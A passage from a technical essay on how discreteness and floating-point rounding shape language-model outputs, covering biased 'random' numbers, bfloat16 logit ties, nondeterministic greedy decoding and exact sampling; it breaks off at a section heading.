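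These choices, and the wording of the prompt, can change the result greatly. Huang and Liu studied how three related models chose a number between 1 and 30. Among the whole numbers in that range, 17 had a share of 0.79 in Qwen3-4B and 0.82 in a variant of it, while Qwen3-8B gave 15 a share of 0.53 and 17 a share of 0.47. Ansari asked for a *random* integer, had the reply start with "Answer: ", and found 0.957 for 17 in Qwen3-8B. A model's probability of choosing 17 therefore depends on the prompt, the opening of the reply and the stopping rule.

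### Turning digits into a density

Researchers sometimes want a density from a model that writes digits, usually to compare the model with forecasting methods that produce one. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*. They wrote a series of measurements as text, let the model continue it, and read the continuation as a forecast.

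Their conversion treats a written number as an interval. With one digit after the point, "0.7" stands for everything from 0.7 up to 0.8. They spread the probability of the text evenly over the interval, so the density is the probability divided by the width. If the digit 7 has probability 0.30, the density is 0.30/0.1 = 3. With a second digit, and a probability of 0.25 for a 2 after the 7, the text "0.72" has probability 0.075 and the density between 0.72 and 0.73 is 0.075/0.01 = 7.5. In general, for n digits after the point in base B,

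density = probability of the text × Bⁿ.

Every value must have the same number of digits after the decimal point, or the intervals for "0.7" and "0.72" would overlap. Gruver and colleagues fixed that number in advance and left out the decimal point, which was then redundant. They didn't limit the number of digits before the point, so there are infinitely many intervals, but only countably many.

The researchers add the even spread inside each interval. The model supplies only the intervals' probabilities, and its written output still has a distribution made of atoms. The conversion works only if each new digit divides its interval fairly evenly, as it would for a density. Suppose that after "0.7" each of the next two digits is 0 with probability 0.9. The density just above 0.7 is then 3 with one digit, 27 with two and 243 with three. If the pattern continues, the density grows without limit,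 because the model is in effect placing an atom at 0.7, which no density can represent.

Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, studied how many digits to use. They attached a small network that writes digits to a system that predicts numbers, and trained it on examples. Three digits in base ten distinguish 1,000 intervals with a vocabulary of only ten tokens. For binary digits and data with a smooth density f on [0,1], they proved that the expected squared error, added up over the interval, is approximately

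(2^(−2k)/12) × ∫ f′(y)² dy + 2ᵏ/N,

where k is the number of digits, N is the number of training examples and f′ is the slope of the density. The first term is the error from treating a sloping density as flat within each interval, and each extra digit divides it by four. The second is the error from having few examples in each interval, and each extra digit doubles it.

Song and Bahri tested the formula on a bell curve centred on 0.5, with standard deviation 0.25 and the tails outside [0,1] cut off. For 16,384 examples, the formula gives an error of about 0.0041 with four digits, 0.0027 with five and 0.0041 with six, and about five digits worked best in their experiments. With only 1,024 examples and more than nine digits, the network's error was lower than the formula gives. The proof assumes a network that can fit any distribution over the intervals perfectly, and they suggest that the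 real network tends to learn smooth distributions and so ignores some of the noise.

### Asking a model for a random number

Asking for a random number is a convenient way to test where the atoms are, because we know what the probabilities should be. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) asked six models for a random number from 1 to 5, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100. He used seven languages and six temperatures and made 100 calls for each combination, 75,600 in all. According to Ansari's summary, the most common answers were 3 and 4 for the range 1 to 5, 5 and 7 for 1 to 10, and 37, 47 and 73 for 1 to 100.

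One of the six, DeepSeek-R1, writes out its reasoning before it answers. In one case it described a method that used seven coin flips to produce a number from 0 to 127, then added 1 to any result up to 99 and subtracted 28 from any larger one. It wrote that each outcome would map uniquely to a number between 1 and 100. But the numbers from 72 to 99 each arise in two ways, so they are twice as likely as the others. The model also generated the "flips" itself, as tokens drawn from its own skewed probabilities.

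A hundred calls are too few to measure how often a model gives a rare answer. Ansari instead calculated the probability of every number for 18 families of small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. As a check, he drew 5,000 replies from one model. Its most likely number had a calculated probability of 0.579 and a sampled frequency of 0.587. In 15 families he could compare the *base* model, trained only to continue text, with the version its developers tuned to follow instructions. He measured non-uniformity as the share of probability that would have to move to make all the numbers equally likely. For 30 numbers, this ranges from 0 to about 0.967, the value for a model that always gives the same answer.

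| Model | Non-uniformity, base | Non-uniformity, tuned | Likeliest number, base | Likeliest number, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

All 15 tuned models were less uniform than their base versions. In gemma-3-4b the probability of 17 rose from about 0.03 to 0.9996, so two independent requests would produce the same "random" number more than 99 per cent of the time. The most likely number differed among the tuned models, and in five of the families 17 became less likely. The tuned models almost never gave either end of the range. In the range up to 100 they also almost never gave a multiple of 10, although the base models gave multiples of 10 about as often as chance would predict. Ansari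 also tested whether the sampler was responsible, but truncated sampling at a common setting typically moved only 3.5 per cent of the probability.

These were whole numbers, so their distribution had to have atoms. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, also asked for draws from continuous distributions, including the uniform distribution on [0,1] and the Gaussian. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions, with 1,000 draws for each. When the models wrote all 1,000 draws in one reply, the best model passed a statistical test on 40 per cent of the distributions and the median model passed on 7 per cent. When each draw came from a separate request, 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution, and the other passed only on a biased coin.

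A written number has only a few digits and so can never have a continuous distribution, but rounding can't account for failures this large. The test compares the proportion of draws below each point in two samples, and with 1,000 draws in each it rejects at a difference of about 0.073. Rounding perfect uniform draws to two decimals changes these proportions by at most 0.005. For the uniform target, Zhao and colleagues also measured how far, on average, the probability would have to move along the line to correct the distribution. With separate requests, no model did better than 0.15, where always answering 0.5 would score 0.25. A finer grid would not have corrected this, because the models put their atoms in the wrong places.

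The same thing happened in tasks that did not require a number. When told to distribute the correct answers to multiple-choice questions evenly over four positions, GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6 per cent of them at C and 4.5 per cent at A.

### Rounded forecasts and stated confidence

At least some forecasting researchers expect models to favour round numbers when stating probabilities. One prompt in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes the instruction that predictions should "not unnecessarily favour round numbers". If a model's forecasts were spread evenly over the multiples of 5 per cent from 5 to 95, two unrelated forecasts would be identical 1 time in 19, and more often if the spread were uneven. A ranking method that assumes no ties would therefore encounter them often.

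One can also get a finer forecast by averaging all the model's candidate answers. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) weights each answer by the probability of the token that writes it. If 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the forecast is 0.71, a number the model might never have written. Different questions are then less likely to get exactly the same forecast, but the distribution is still not continuous, because the average is a function of the prompt and there are only countably many prompts.

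Evidence about stated confidence is more direct. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had three models answer mathematics questions and state how likely each answer was to be right, ten times per question. Most stated values were among a few high numbers, and fewer than 5 per cent were below 0.5. The pattern was similar for wrong answers.

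Atoms make calibration easier to check. Wang and colleagues call a model perfectly calibrated if, almost surely, an answer with stated confidence C is correct with probability C. Because C has atoms, "almost surely" means "for every value that the model states with positive probability", and a researcher can collect all the answers with confidence 0.9 and count how many are correct. The conditional probability is an ordinary ratio, so the difficulty with great circles on a sphere doesn't arise. If C had a density, a researcher would hardly ever see the same value twice and would have to group nearby values.

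The atoms are also hard to move. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Wang and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which the model chooses among fixed confidence values, where value i has logit ηᵢ and probability πᵢ. If uᵢ is the expected reward for stating value i and J is the average reward, then the rate at which J changes with the logit is

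∂J/∂ηᵢ = πᵢ(uᵢ − J).

Because of the factor πᵢ, training barely reinforces a value that the model almost never states, however good that value would be. If one value has probability 0.99 and the rewards differ by at most 1, the absolute values of these rates sum to at most 0.02. Softmax gives every value a positive probability, but training may barely affect some of them. In an experiment with Qwen3-8B, the trained model's success rate was 39.1 per cent lower on a hard benchmark than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7 per cent lower.

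### Fitting a density to discrete data

The opposite mistake is to treat discrete data as continuous when training a model. Researchers often fit a density to images and judge the fit by *log-likelihood*, the average logarithm of the density at the data points. A higher value is supposed to mean a better model. But the recorded colour values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis et al., 2015) warns that a density can then achieve an arbitrarily high log-likelihood, even on new data.

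For example, a model of a single colour value could place a narrow spike of width w at each of the 256 whole numbers and give each spike probability 1/256. The density at every whole number is then 1/(256w). With w = 2⁻²⁰ this is 2¹², so the log-likelihood in base 2 is 12. With w = 2⁻³⁰ it is 22, and it grows without limit as w shrinks. This model contains no information about images except that colour values are whole numbers. It would score just as high on new images, because their values are whole numbers too. A model that assigned probabilities instead of densities could never score above 0, since no probability exceeds 1, and it would score −8 if it gave all 256 values equal probability.

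As a remedy, Theis and colleagues describe adding noise drawn uniformly from [0,1] to every value before evaluating the density. A recorded 17, for example, becomes a number between 17 and 18. The noisy values almost always fall outside the spikes, where the density is zero, so the spiked model's log-likelihood drops to minus infinity.

For any density q, let Q(x) be the probability that q gives to the interval from x to x + 1. These values of Q define a discrete model of the whole numbers. The logarithm curves downwards, so the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, and therefore

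average of log q(x + u) over the noise u ≤ log Q(x) ≤ 0.

Suppose every pixel is 17. A density of 1 between 17 and 18 scores 0. A density of 1.5 on the left half of that interval and 0.5 on the right half scores ½ log₂ 1.5 + ½ log₂ 0.5 ≈ −0.21. Adding structure finer than the data can only lower the score. The bound also relates the score to compression, because −log₂ Q(x), averaged over the data, is the number of bits needed to store the data with an ideal compression scheme based on Q.

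The remedy became common practice. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) trained all its models with added noise. But densities fitted to images can still be very sensitive to tiny changes in colour values. *Autoregressive Generative Modeling with Noise Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2022) raised or lowered these values by 1 out of 255, a change that people can hardly see. The models' log-likelihoods fell by enough to undermine recent progress from one model to the next. The paper interprets this as a sign that the densities depended too heavily on details that have little to do with what an image shows.

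The noise also has to be as wide as the actual gaps between values in the data. Suppose someone fits a density to a model's written forecasts and adds noise one percentage point wide because the forecasts are whole percentages. If nearly all the forecasts are multiples of 5, four out of every five one-point intervals will be almost empty, and the best-fitting density will be about five times too high in the remaining one. This pattern comes from the model's rounding, not from the events it was forecasting, and noise five points wide would remove it.

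## How often do exact ties and exact zeros occur in computer arithmetic?

A proof that treats logits as real numbers can show that ties have probability zero. But on machines that store logits in bfloat16, the two most likely tokens tie exactly at roughly one step in a hundred. In float32, the rate should be closer to one in several million. The rates differ because float32 has smaller gaps between the numbers it can store, and a short calculation gives both figures.

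### The chance of a tie

Take the two highest logits at some point in a text, before any rounding, and call the gap between them g. Rounding to spacing h divides the number line into cells of width h, and every number in a cell becomes the same stored value. The two logits tie if they lie in the same cell, which means that no boundary between cells falls in the gap. If g is larger than h, a boundary always does. If g is smaller, and the logits are equally likely to lie anywhere relative to the boundaries, a boundary falls in the gap with probability g/h. Now let the gap vary from one token to the next, with density f near zero. Adding up over all gaps shorter than h gives

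P(tie) ≈ ∫₀ʰ f × (1 − g/h) dg = f × h / 2.

Suppose f = 0.3, so about 3 per cent of steps have a gap below 0.1. With logits near 20, the spacing in bfloat16 is 0.125 and the chance of a tie is about 1.9 per cent. The chance falls to about 0.23 per cent in float16 and about 3 in 10 million in float32. Logits near 40 would tie twice as often, because the spacing doubles at 32.

The formula assumes that f hardly changes between 0 and h, that both logits lie between the same two powers of two, and that the software rounds only once, at the end. Real models round after nearly every operation, so the result is an estimate. A trained model's logits have a discrete distribution, which has no density, but the density in the formula only has to estimate how often the gap is small before rounding. Rounding then turns some of these small gaps into ties.

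Measurements agree with this reasonably well. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), about 1 per cent of positions had a gap below 0.1 and about 1 in 10,000 below 0.001. Both figures imply a density of about 0.1, so f is fairly flat near zero. At a spacing of 0.125, the formula then gives ties at 0.6 per cent of steps. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, counted actual ties in bfloat16 for 54 combinations of a model and a set of texts. Ties made up 0.15 to 6.21 per cent of steps, with a median of 1.16 per cent.

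The formula can also estimate how often a particular model's logits tie. In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and R (2026) ran Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, in bfloat16 and found a stored gap of 0.375 or less at 10.9 per cent of positions. If the spacing was 0.125 throughout, each of those gaps must have been 0, 0.125, 0.25 or 0.375. As before, each nonzero gap has probability f × h and a gap of zero has half that, so the four probabilities add up to 3.5 × f × h. Since this total is 10.9 per cent, ties should occur at about 1.6 per cent of positions, which is well within the range that Felicio measured.

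### Repeats among many draws

A tie for first place involves only two numbers. When a program draws thousands of numbers, any two of them can match, and the number of pairs grows roughly as the square of the number of draws. If there are N equally likely values, the probability that n draws are all different is approximately

exp(−n(n − 1)/(2N)).

In a continuous model, the chance that a program draws the same number twice is zero, however many numbers it draws. When a computer instead draws from N equally likely values, the chance of a repeat reaches one half after about √(2N ln 2) draws. For 2²⁴ values, that is about 4,800 draws, and after 10,000 draws the chance is about 95 per cent. Numbers drawn uniformly between 16 and 32 and rounded to bfloat16 have an even chance of a repeat after 14 draws.

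A coincidence that is very unlikely each time can still be almost certain to happen eventually if it has enough chances, and training a neural network provides a great many.

### The slope of ReLU at zero

Training changes a network's weights in small steps. At each step, the software multiplies slopes backwards through the layers to calculate how the error would respond to a small change in each weight. This method is called *backpropagation*, and the list of responses is the *gradient*. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) has slope 0 for negative inputs and slope 1 for positive ones. Its graph has a corner at exactly zero, where the slope is undefined, so programmers have to pick a value. The common software libraries PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX use 0.

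*Numerical influence of ReLU’(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in exact arithmetic, the slope chosen for ReLU at zero makes no difference to training, with probability one, if the starting weights are drawn uniformly from a box and the step size uniformly from an interval. Training then produces the same weights at every step for any choice of slope. The proof shows that the choice can matter only for weights on a finite number of smooth surfaces, which have no volume in the space of all weights. The random step size keeps training from landing on these surfaces later.

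Bertoin and colleagues then trained two copies of a network on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, with the same starting weights and the same sequence of 128-image batches. One copy used slope 0 and the other slope 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the copies remained identical until step 65, when the total difference between their weights jumped from exactly zero to more than one. At that step, an input to the first hidden layer was exactly zero. A second run with slope 0 matched the first slope-0 run exactly, and in 64-bit arithmetic slopes 0 and 1 gave the same weights.

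They attribute the zero to rounding, which sets values below a certain threshold to zero. But float32 underflow happens only below about 10⁻⁴⁵, and the smallest inputs in their batches were typically between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. Cancellation is a more likely cause. Float32 numbers between 1/2 and 1 are multiples of 2⁻²⁴, so if a sum of such numbers nearly cancels, the result is also a multiple of 2⁻²⁴, and zero is one of the few available values. If the inputs have a density of about 1 near zero, each has about a 1 in 16.8 million chance of being exactly zero. The first hidden layer had 2,000 units, so 65 batches of 128 images gave it 16.6 million inputs. This rough estimate suggests that about one of them would be exactly zero.

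Bertoin and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of random weights for a ReLU network with three hidden layers of 256 units and ran all of MNIST through each. In 16-bit arithmetic, every set of weights had at least one batch for which setting ReLU's slope at zero to 0 gave a different gradient from setting it to 1. This happened for 40 per cent of the sets in 32-bit arithmetic and for none in 64-bit. Where the gradients differed, the median difference was 25 times the size of the slope-0 gradient in 32-bit arithmetic and 117 times in 16-bit.

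The paper also reports that 0.05 per cent of individual batches were affected in 16 bits and 0.0002 per cent in 32 bits. The 32-bit figure looks too low. Even with one image per batch, MNIST's 60,000 training images would give each set of weights only 0.12 affected batches on average, which is too few for 40 per cent of the sets to have one.

The choice of slope could also affect how well a network learned. Slopes further than about 0.1 from zero lowered the accuracy on new images of VGG11, a network trained in float32 to classify small photographs. With ResNet50, a larger network, and the ImageNet photographs, changing the slope from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy from around 75 per cent to 63 per cent in one run and 55 per cent in another. These were only two runs, and Bertoin and colleagues did not retune the step size for each slope as they had in the smaller experiments.

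More exact zeros did not always do more damage. Batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network, made the choice of slope change a gradient more often in 32 bits, but it removed that choice's effect on VGG11's accuracy. The default slope of 0 worked well throughout, so people using the standard libraries were already avoiding the problem.

This is now mostly history, because many current language models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use smooth functions that have no corner at zero. Later theory on ReLU networks has looked at a different effect of rounding. A ReLU network computes a function made of straight pieces, and some of the best theoretical results about what such networks can approximate use a number of pieces that grows exponentially with the number of layers. Karner, Kazeev and Petersen proved in *Limitations of neural network training due to numerical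 instability of backpropagation* (2023) that, under certain assumptions about training, rounding errors in the gradient make it very unlikely that a network will keep that many pieces. Rounding can therefore also make a finely tuned set of weights practically unreachable. In their experiments, precision mattered less than the theorem might suggest, because the trained networks had far fewer pieces than the bound allows.

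### Breaking ties in greedy decoding

*Greedy decoding*, which most software uses at temperature zero, always takes the token with the highest logit, so it needs a rule for ties. SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, takes the tied token that comes first in the vocabulary, according to *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026). This rule is arbitrary, but the same stored logits always give the same token. Choosing at random among the tied tokens instead would make "deterministic" decoding random at perhaps one step in a hundred.

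Theorists often assume that ties don't occur. *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025), which studies decoding methods that look several tokens ahead, calls ties "a curse" and restricts one part of its analysis to distributions without any. Ties could still occur in its simulations, which kept whichever tied path came up first. The restriction is reasonable for a theorem about real-valued probabilities, but at Felicio's median rate, a 1,000-token answer in bfloat16 would contain about a dozen ties.

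A fixed rule guarantees the same text only if the logits are the same each time, and often they aren't. The result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, where the next representable number after 1 is about 1.0078. If you add the two small numbers first, you get 0.0043, which is more than half the spacing, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If you start with 1 and add the small numbers one at a time, each is less than half the spacing and is rounded away, so the total is 1. In float32, both orders give the same result.

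A model computes each logit by adding up many products. A graphics processor (GPU) may split the sum into parts and combine the partial totals. Servers process many requests together in a *batch*, and the routines that do the arithmetic, called *kernels*, can split sums differently depending on the batch's size. In one example from *Detent* (2026), an attention kernel uses the batch to decide how many parts to split its sums into. The logits for your prompt can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

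Yuan and colleagues attribute the differences partly to the order in which parallel threads happen to run. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) quotes this explanation but argues that the main cause is variation in batch size. The usual kernels add in a fixed order for a given batch size, so repeating a matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same numbers every time. Khan and R's results fit this account, since none of the outputs changed when they reran 60 prompts in exactly the same way.

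Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

Changes like this happen where two tokens nearly tie. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent, while another gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. At T = 1, the logarithm of the ratio of two softmax probabilities equals the gap between their logits. This gap is 0.125 in the first run, exactly one bfloat16 spacing for logits between 16 and 32, and practically zero in the second, so a single rounding step was probably enough to change the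 word. The top candidates seldom change. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared bfloat16 with float16 in a small model. For prompts whose outputs diverged, the two formats had almost exactly the same top two tokens at the final layer, but ranked the same token first in only 76 per cent of cases.

Once one token differs, the model continues from different text. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests alone and then again in batches of varying size. Outputs often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, the outputs for most requests had almost no further stretches of matching text.

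### How often the text changes

Yuan and colleagues tested four models on mathematics and programming problems under 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes out long reasoning before it answers. On the MATH500 benchmark, over 90 per cent of its outputs differed between configurations in bfloat16, compared with 2.2 per cent in float32.

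On AIME'24, which has only 30 problems, the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across configurations was 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16, 5.74 in float16 and zero in float32. On the larger MATH500, it was about one point in bfloat16. A researcher who compared two models on AIME'24 by running each once with greedy decoding could easily mistake a rounding effect for a real difference.

Khan and R measured the effects of smaller changes in how the software runs the model, compared with processing one prompt at a time and generating one token at a time. Processing four prompts together changed the text within 128 tokens for 69 per cent of 150 prompts, and padding each prompt to a standard length changed it for 68 per cent. *Speculative decoding*, in which a faster method guesses several tokens and the model checks them all at once, changed it for 60 per cent, although in exact arithmetic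 it gives the same text as ordinary greedy decoding. The 60 per cent figure corresponds to a steady risk of about 0.7 per cent per token, and at that rate a 1,000-token answer would almost certainly change somewhere. Bigger batches don't necessarily make a change more likely. For one prompt tested in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a batch of 8 changed the text from token 58 onwards, while batches of 32 and 128 did not change it.

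All 296 first divergences between Khan and R's outputs occurred where the top two logits differed by 0.375 or less, although only 10.9 per cent of positions have a gap that small. *FACT* (2026) compared speculative with ordinary decoding on the same preceding text. In bfloat16 the two methods disagreed at 128 of 12,800 positions, and about 92 per cent of these were exact ties. In a separate float32 test they agreed at all 52,224 positions.

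Breaking a tie differently can change the text, but there is no obvious reason to expect better or worse answers, because the model scores the tied tokens equally. In tests of 60 problems each, *FACT* found that speculative and ordinary decoding were equally accurate on mathematics, and that speculative decoding was 3.3 percentage points more accurate on programming. The uncertainty was several points in either direction, so these tests can't rule out a modest effect.

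### What the repairs cost

The formula f × h / 2 suggests that reducing either the spacing h or the density f of small gaps would make ties less frequent. Developers can also leave the ties alone and make the software add in the same order every time.

Float32 reduces the spacing between representable numbers but, according to Yuan and colleagues, takes about twice the memory and time of bfloat16. They propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to float32 just before each calculation. It used 34 per cent less memory than full float32, and fewer than 3.4 per cent of outputs diverged. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism* found that, across different types of GPU, the median gap where outputs first diverged was 0.125 in bfloat16 and below 0.0001 with LayerCast.

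In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) instead reduced f by training a model to leave larger gaps between its top two tokens. This cut the number of changed tokens by 35 per cent and the share of diverging outputs from 53.8 to 38.1 per cent, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The median gap at the remaining changes was still 0.125, as expected, because the training did not alter the spacing.

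*Batch-invariant* kernels add the terms for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short outputs took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode produced 24 to 36 per cent fewer tokens per second. In a test with 11 simultaneous requests, speed fell by 56 per cent even though only one user needed reproducible output. The guarantee covers only one combination of hardware and software, so a different GPU may give a different answer.

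Keeping the batch size fixed slows the server less than using batch-invariant kernels. Most kernels already process every request in a batch of a given size the same way, so the server can fill empty places with dummy requests and keep using the fast kernels. *BlockLock* (2026) measured a slowdown of 5.4 to 6.9 per cent for a fixed-batch method, while batch-invariant kernels more than doubled the running time. Gond and colleagues let the server generate tokens at full speed, then recheck them in groups of fixed size only for users who ask for it. In their test with 11 requests, this method ran within 3 per cent of the ordinary software's speed.

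Rechecking only exact ties doesn't always stop speculative decoding from changing the text. Khan and R recomputed a token in the slower reference manner whenever the top two logits were equal, and the text still changed for 15 of 45 prompts, compared with 27 without the check. When they also recomputed tokens whose top two logits differed by one spacing, 0.125, the text changed for none of 100 prompts, but the software ran the model 3.55 times per token, compared with once in ordinary decoding.

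## Does the sampler draw tokens with the probabilities the model assigns?

When a language model generates text one token at a time in float32, the sampler follows the model's probabilities very closely. Rounding makes some rare tokens impossible to draw, but their combined probability is at most a fraction of one per cent. Developers deliberately exclude far more tokens through their settings. Rounding caused more serious problems in another kind of text generator, where it distorted published comparisons. Some versions of a widely used library also occasionally drew items whose weight was exactly zero.

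### How softmax produces an exact zero

Softmax in exact arithmetic gives every token a positive probability as long as the logits are finite. Software usually subtracts the highest logit from all of them before exponentiating, which prevents overflow without changing the probabilities. The top token then has an exponent of 0, and at temperature 1 a token whose logit is d lower has an exponent of −d. The gap d is measured in *nats*, and each nat divides the probability by e (about 2.72).

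A positive number rounds to zero if it is less than half the smallest positive number in the format. The smallest float32 number is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, so an exponential becomes zero when its exponent is below ln(2⁻¹⁵⁰), about −104. The limit is about −93 in bfloat16 and about −17.3 in float16. The software divides the logits by the temperature T first, so a smaller logit gap produces zero at lower temperatures. At T = 0.5, a gap of 8.7 is enough in float16.

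Losing a token that is 104 nats below the top one has a negligible effect, since its probability is less than 10⁻⁴⁵. Underflow matters more in float16. Each lost token has a probability of at most 2⁻²⁵, about one in 34 million, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens the losses could total 0.3 per cent. Well-designed software therefore does this step in float32 even when the model runs in a 16-bit format.

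### Zeros that developers choose

Truncated sampling removes even tokens whose probabilities are far too large to underflow. *Top-k* sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Min-p* sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most likely token's probability. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

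In the example with "all" at 0.44, "the" at 0.33, "your" at 0.15 and "that" at 0.08, top-k with k = 2 leaves only "all" and "the", with probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43. Top-p at 0.9 keeps three words, because the first two add up to only 0.77. Min-p at 0.2 sets a threshold of 0.2 × 0.44 = 0.088, so it also keeps three words and, like the other two methods, makes "that" impossible.

Whether a token can be sampled may depend on the order of the steps. Suppose we use top-k with k = 3 and top-p at 0.8. If top-k comes first, "all" and "the" together have 0.84 of the rescaled probability, so top-p removes "your". If top-p comes first, "all" and "the" together fall short of 0.8, so top-p keeps "your", and top-k then keeps it too. Ruiz, Qin and colleagues (2026) report in *FlashSampling* that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, applies top-k first by default.

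The default settings for the Qwen3 models are k = 20 and p = 0.95. These keep at most 20 of the 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary, so at least 151,916 have probability zero at each step, sometimes including the token that ends the text. Truncation need not affect the quality of the answers much. On 1,319 mathematics questions, a small Qwen3 model running on the baseline software was right 89.6 per cent of the time with truncation and 88.4 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

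A *mask* excludes certain tokens, such as those that would break the grammar of a programming language. The software sets their logits to minus infinity, and the exponential of minus infinity is exactly zero. At least one logit must remain finite, or the distribution is undefined. Subtracting a large number such as 10,000 from the forbidden logits usually has the same effect, but only because of underflow. If a mistake in the rules forbade every token, softmax would cancel the 10,000 and restore the original probabilities, and the software would generate forbidden tokens without reporting an error.

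### Three ways to draw a token

*Inverse-CDF sampling* lays the tokens' probabilities end to end along [0,1]. The software keeps running totals, for example 0.44, 0.77, 0.92 and 1, and returns the first token whose total reaches a random number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Many float32 generators produce only multiples of 2⁻²⁴, so the stretch for a token with a much smaller probability may contain no possible value of u. For a token with probability 2⁻²⁶, the chance that its stretch contains one is roughly one in four. If it does, the sampler draws the token four times as often as it should, and otherwise it never draws the token.

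*Gumbel-max* sampling uses a separate uniform number uᵢ for each token. The software computes the noise

gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ),

which has what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, adds it to the token's logit (already divided by the temperature), and returns the token with the highest sum. This needs no softmax and no running totals.

An *exponential race* gives each token a waiting time Eᵢ = −ln uᵢ, divides it by the token's probability pᵢ, and returns the token with the smallest result. We can think of Eᵢ/pᵢ as the time when token i reaches the finish. Here is one draw with both methods, using logarithms of the probabilities as the logits:

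| Token | pᵢ | uᵢ | Eᵢ = −ln uᵢ | Finishing time Eᵢ/pᵢ | ln pᵢ + gᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 2.74 | −1.01 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.08 | −0.08 |
| your | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| that | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 8.66 | −2.16 |

Both methods choose "your". They always agree when they use the same uniform numbers, because ln pᵢ + gᵢ is the negative logarithm of token i's finishing time, so the token with the highest sum finishes first.

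To see why the probabilities are right, note that Eᵢ exceeds t exactly when uᵢ is less than e^(−t), which has probability e^(−t). The finishing time Eᵢ/pᵢ therefore exceeds t with probability e^(−pᵢt). Token i wins at time t if it finishes then and nobody else has finished before. The probabilities add up to 1, so

P(i wins) = ∫₀^∞ pᵢ e^(−t) dt = pᵢ.

PyTorch's function `torch.multinomial` draws a single token using an equivalent form of the race. It divides each token's probability by that token's waiting time and picks the token with the largest ratio. *Masked Diffusion Models Are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the function as Gumbel-max sampling and notes that language models such as Llama and Mistral rely on it.

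Ruiz and colleagues use Gumbel-max because the work divides easily. Their software splits the vocabulary into blocks, finds the highest noisy logit in each, and compares the winners. They argue that this returns the same token as searching the whole vocabulary with probability one, because the noise is continuous and so the maximum is almost surely unique. In float32, two noisy logits can tie. Applied to the two highest, the formula f × h / 2 gives an estimate. In the race, the winner takes a time of 1 on average, and if token i wins, the others then finish at a combined rate of 1 − pᵢ. The density of the gap at zero is therefore

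f = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …),

which is 0.67 for the four words. With scores between 16 and 32, where h is 2⁻¹⁹, they would tie about once in 1.6 million draws. The result then depends on how the software breaks ties, but the effect on the probabilities is negligible.

The logarithm itself can cause a bigger error. Ruiz and colleagues tested a version of their software with a faster, less accurate logarithm and division. They made 10 million draws and compared the observed frequencies with the expected ones using a chi-squared test. The test rejected the faster version (p = 0.0004) but not the one with the standard logarithm (p = 0.90). Ten million draws are too few to show whether a token with a probability of one in a billion can be drawn, although Ruiz and colleagues call their method exact.

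### The rarest token float32 can reach

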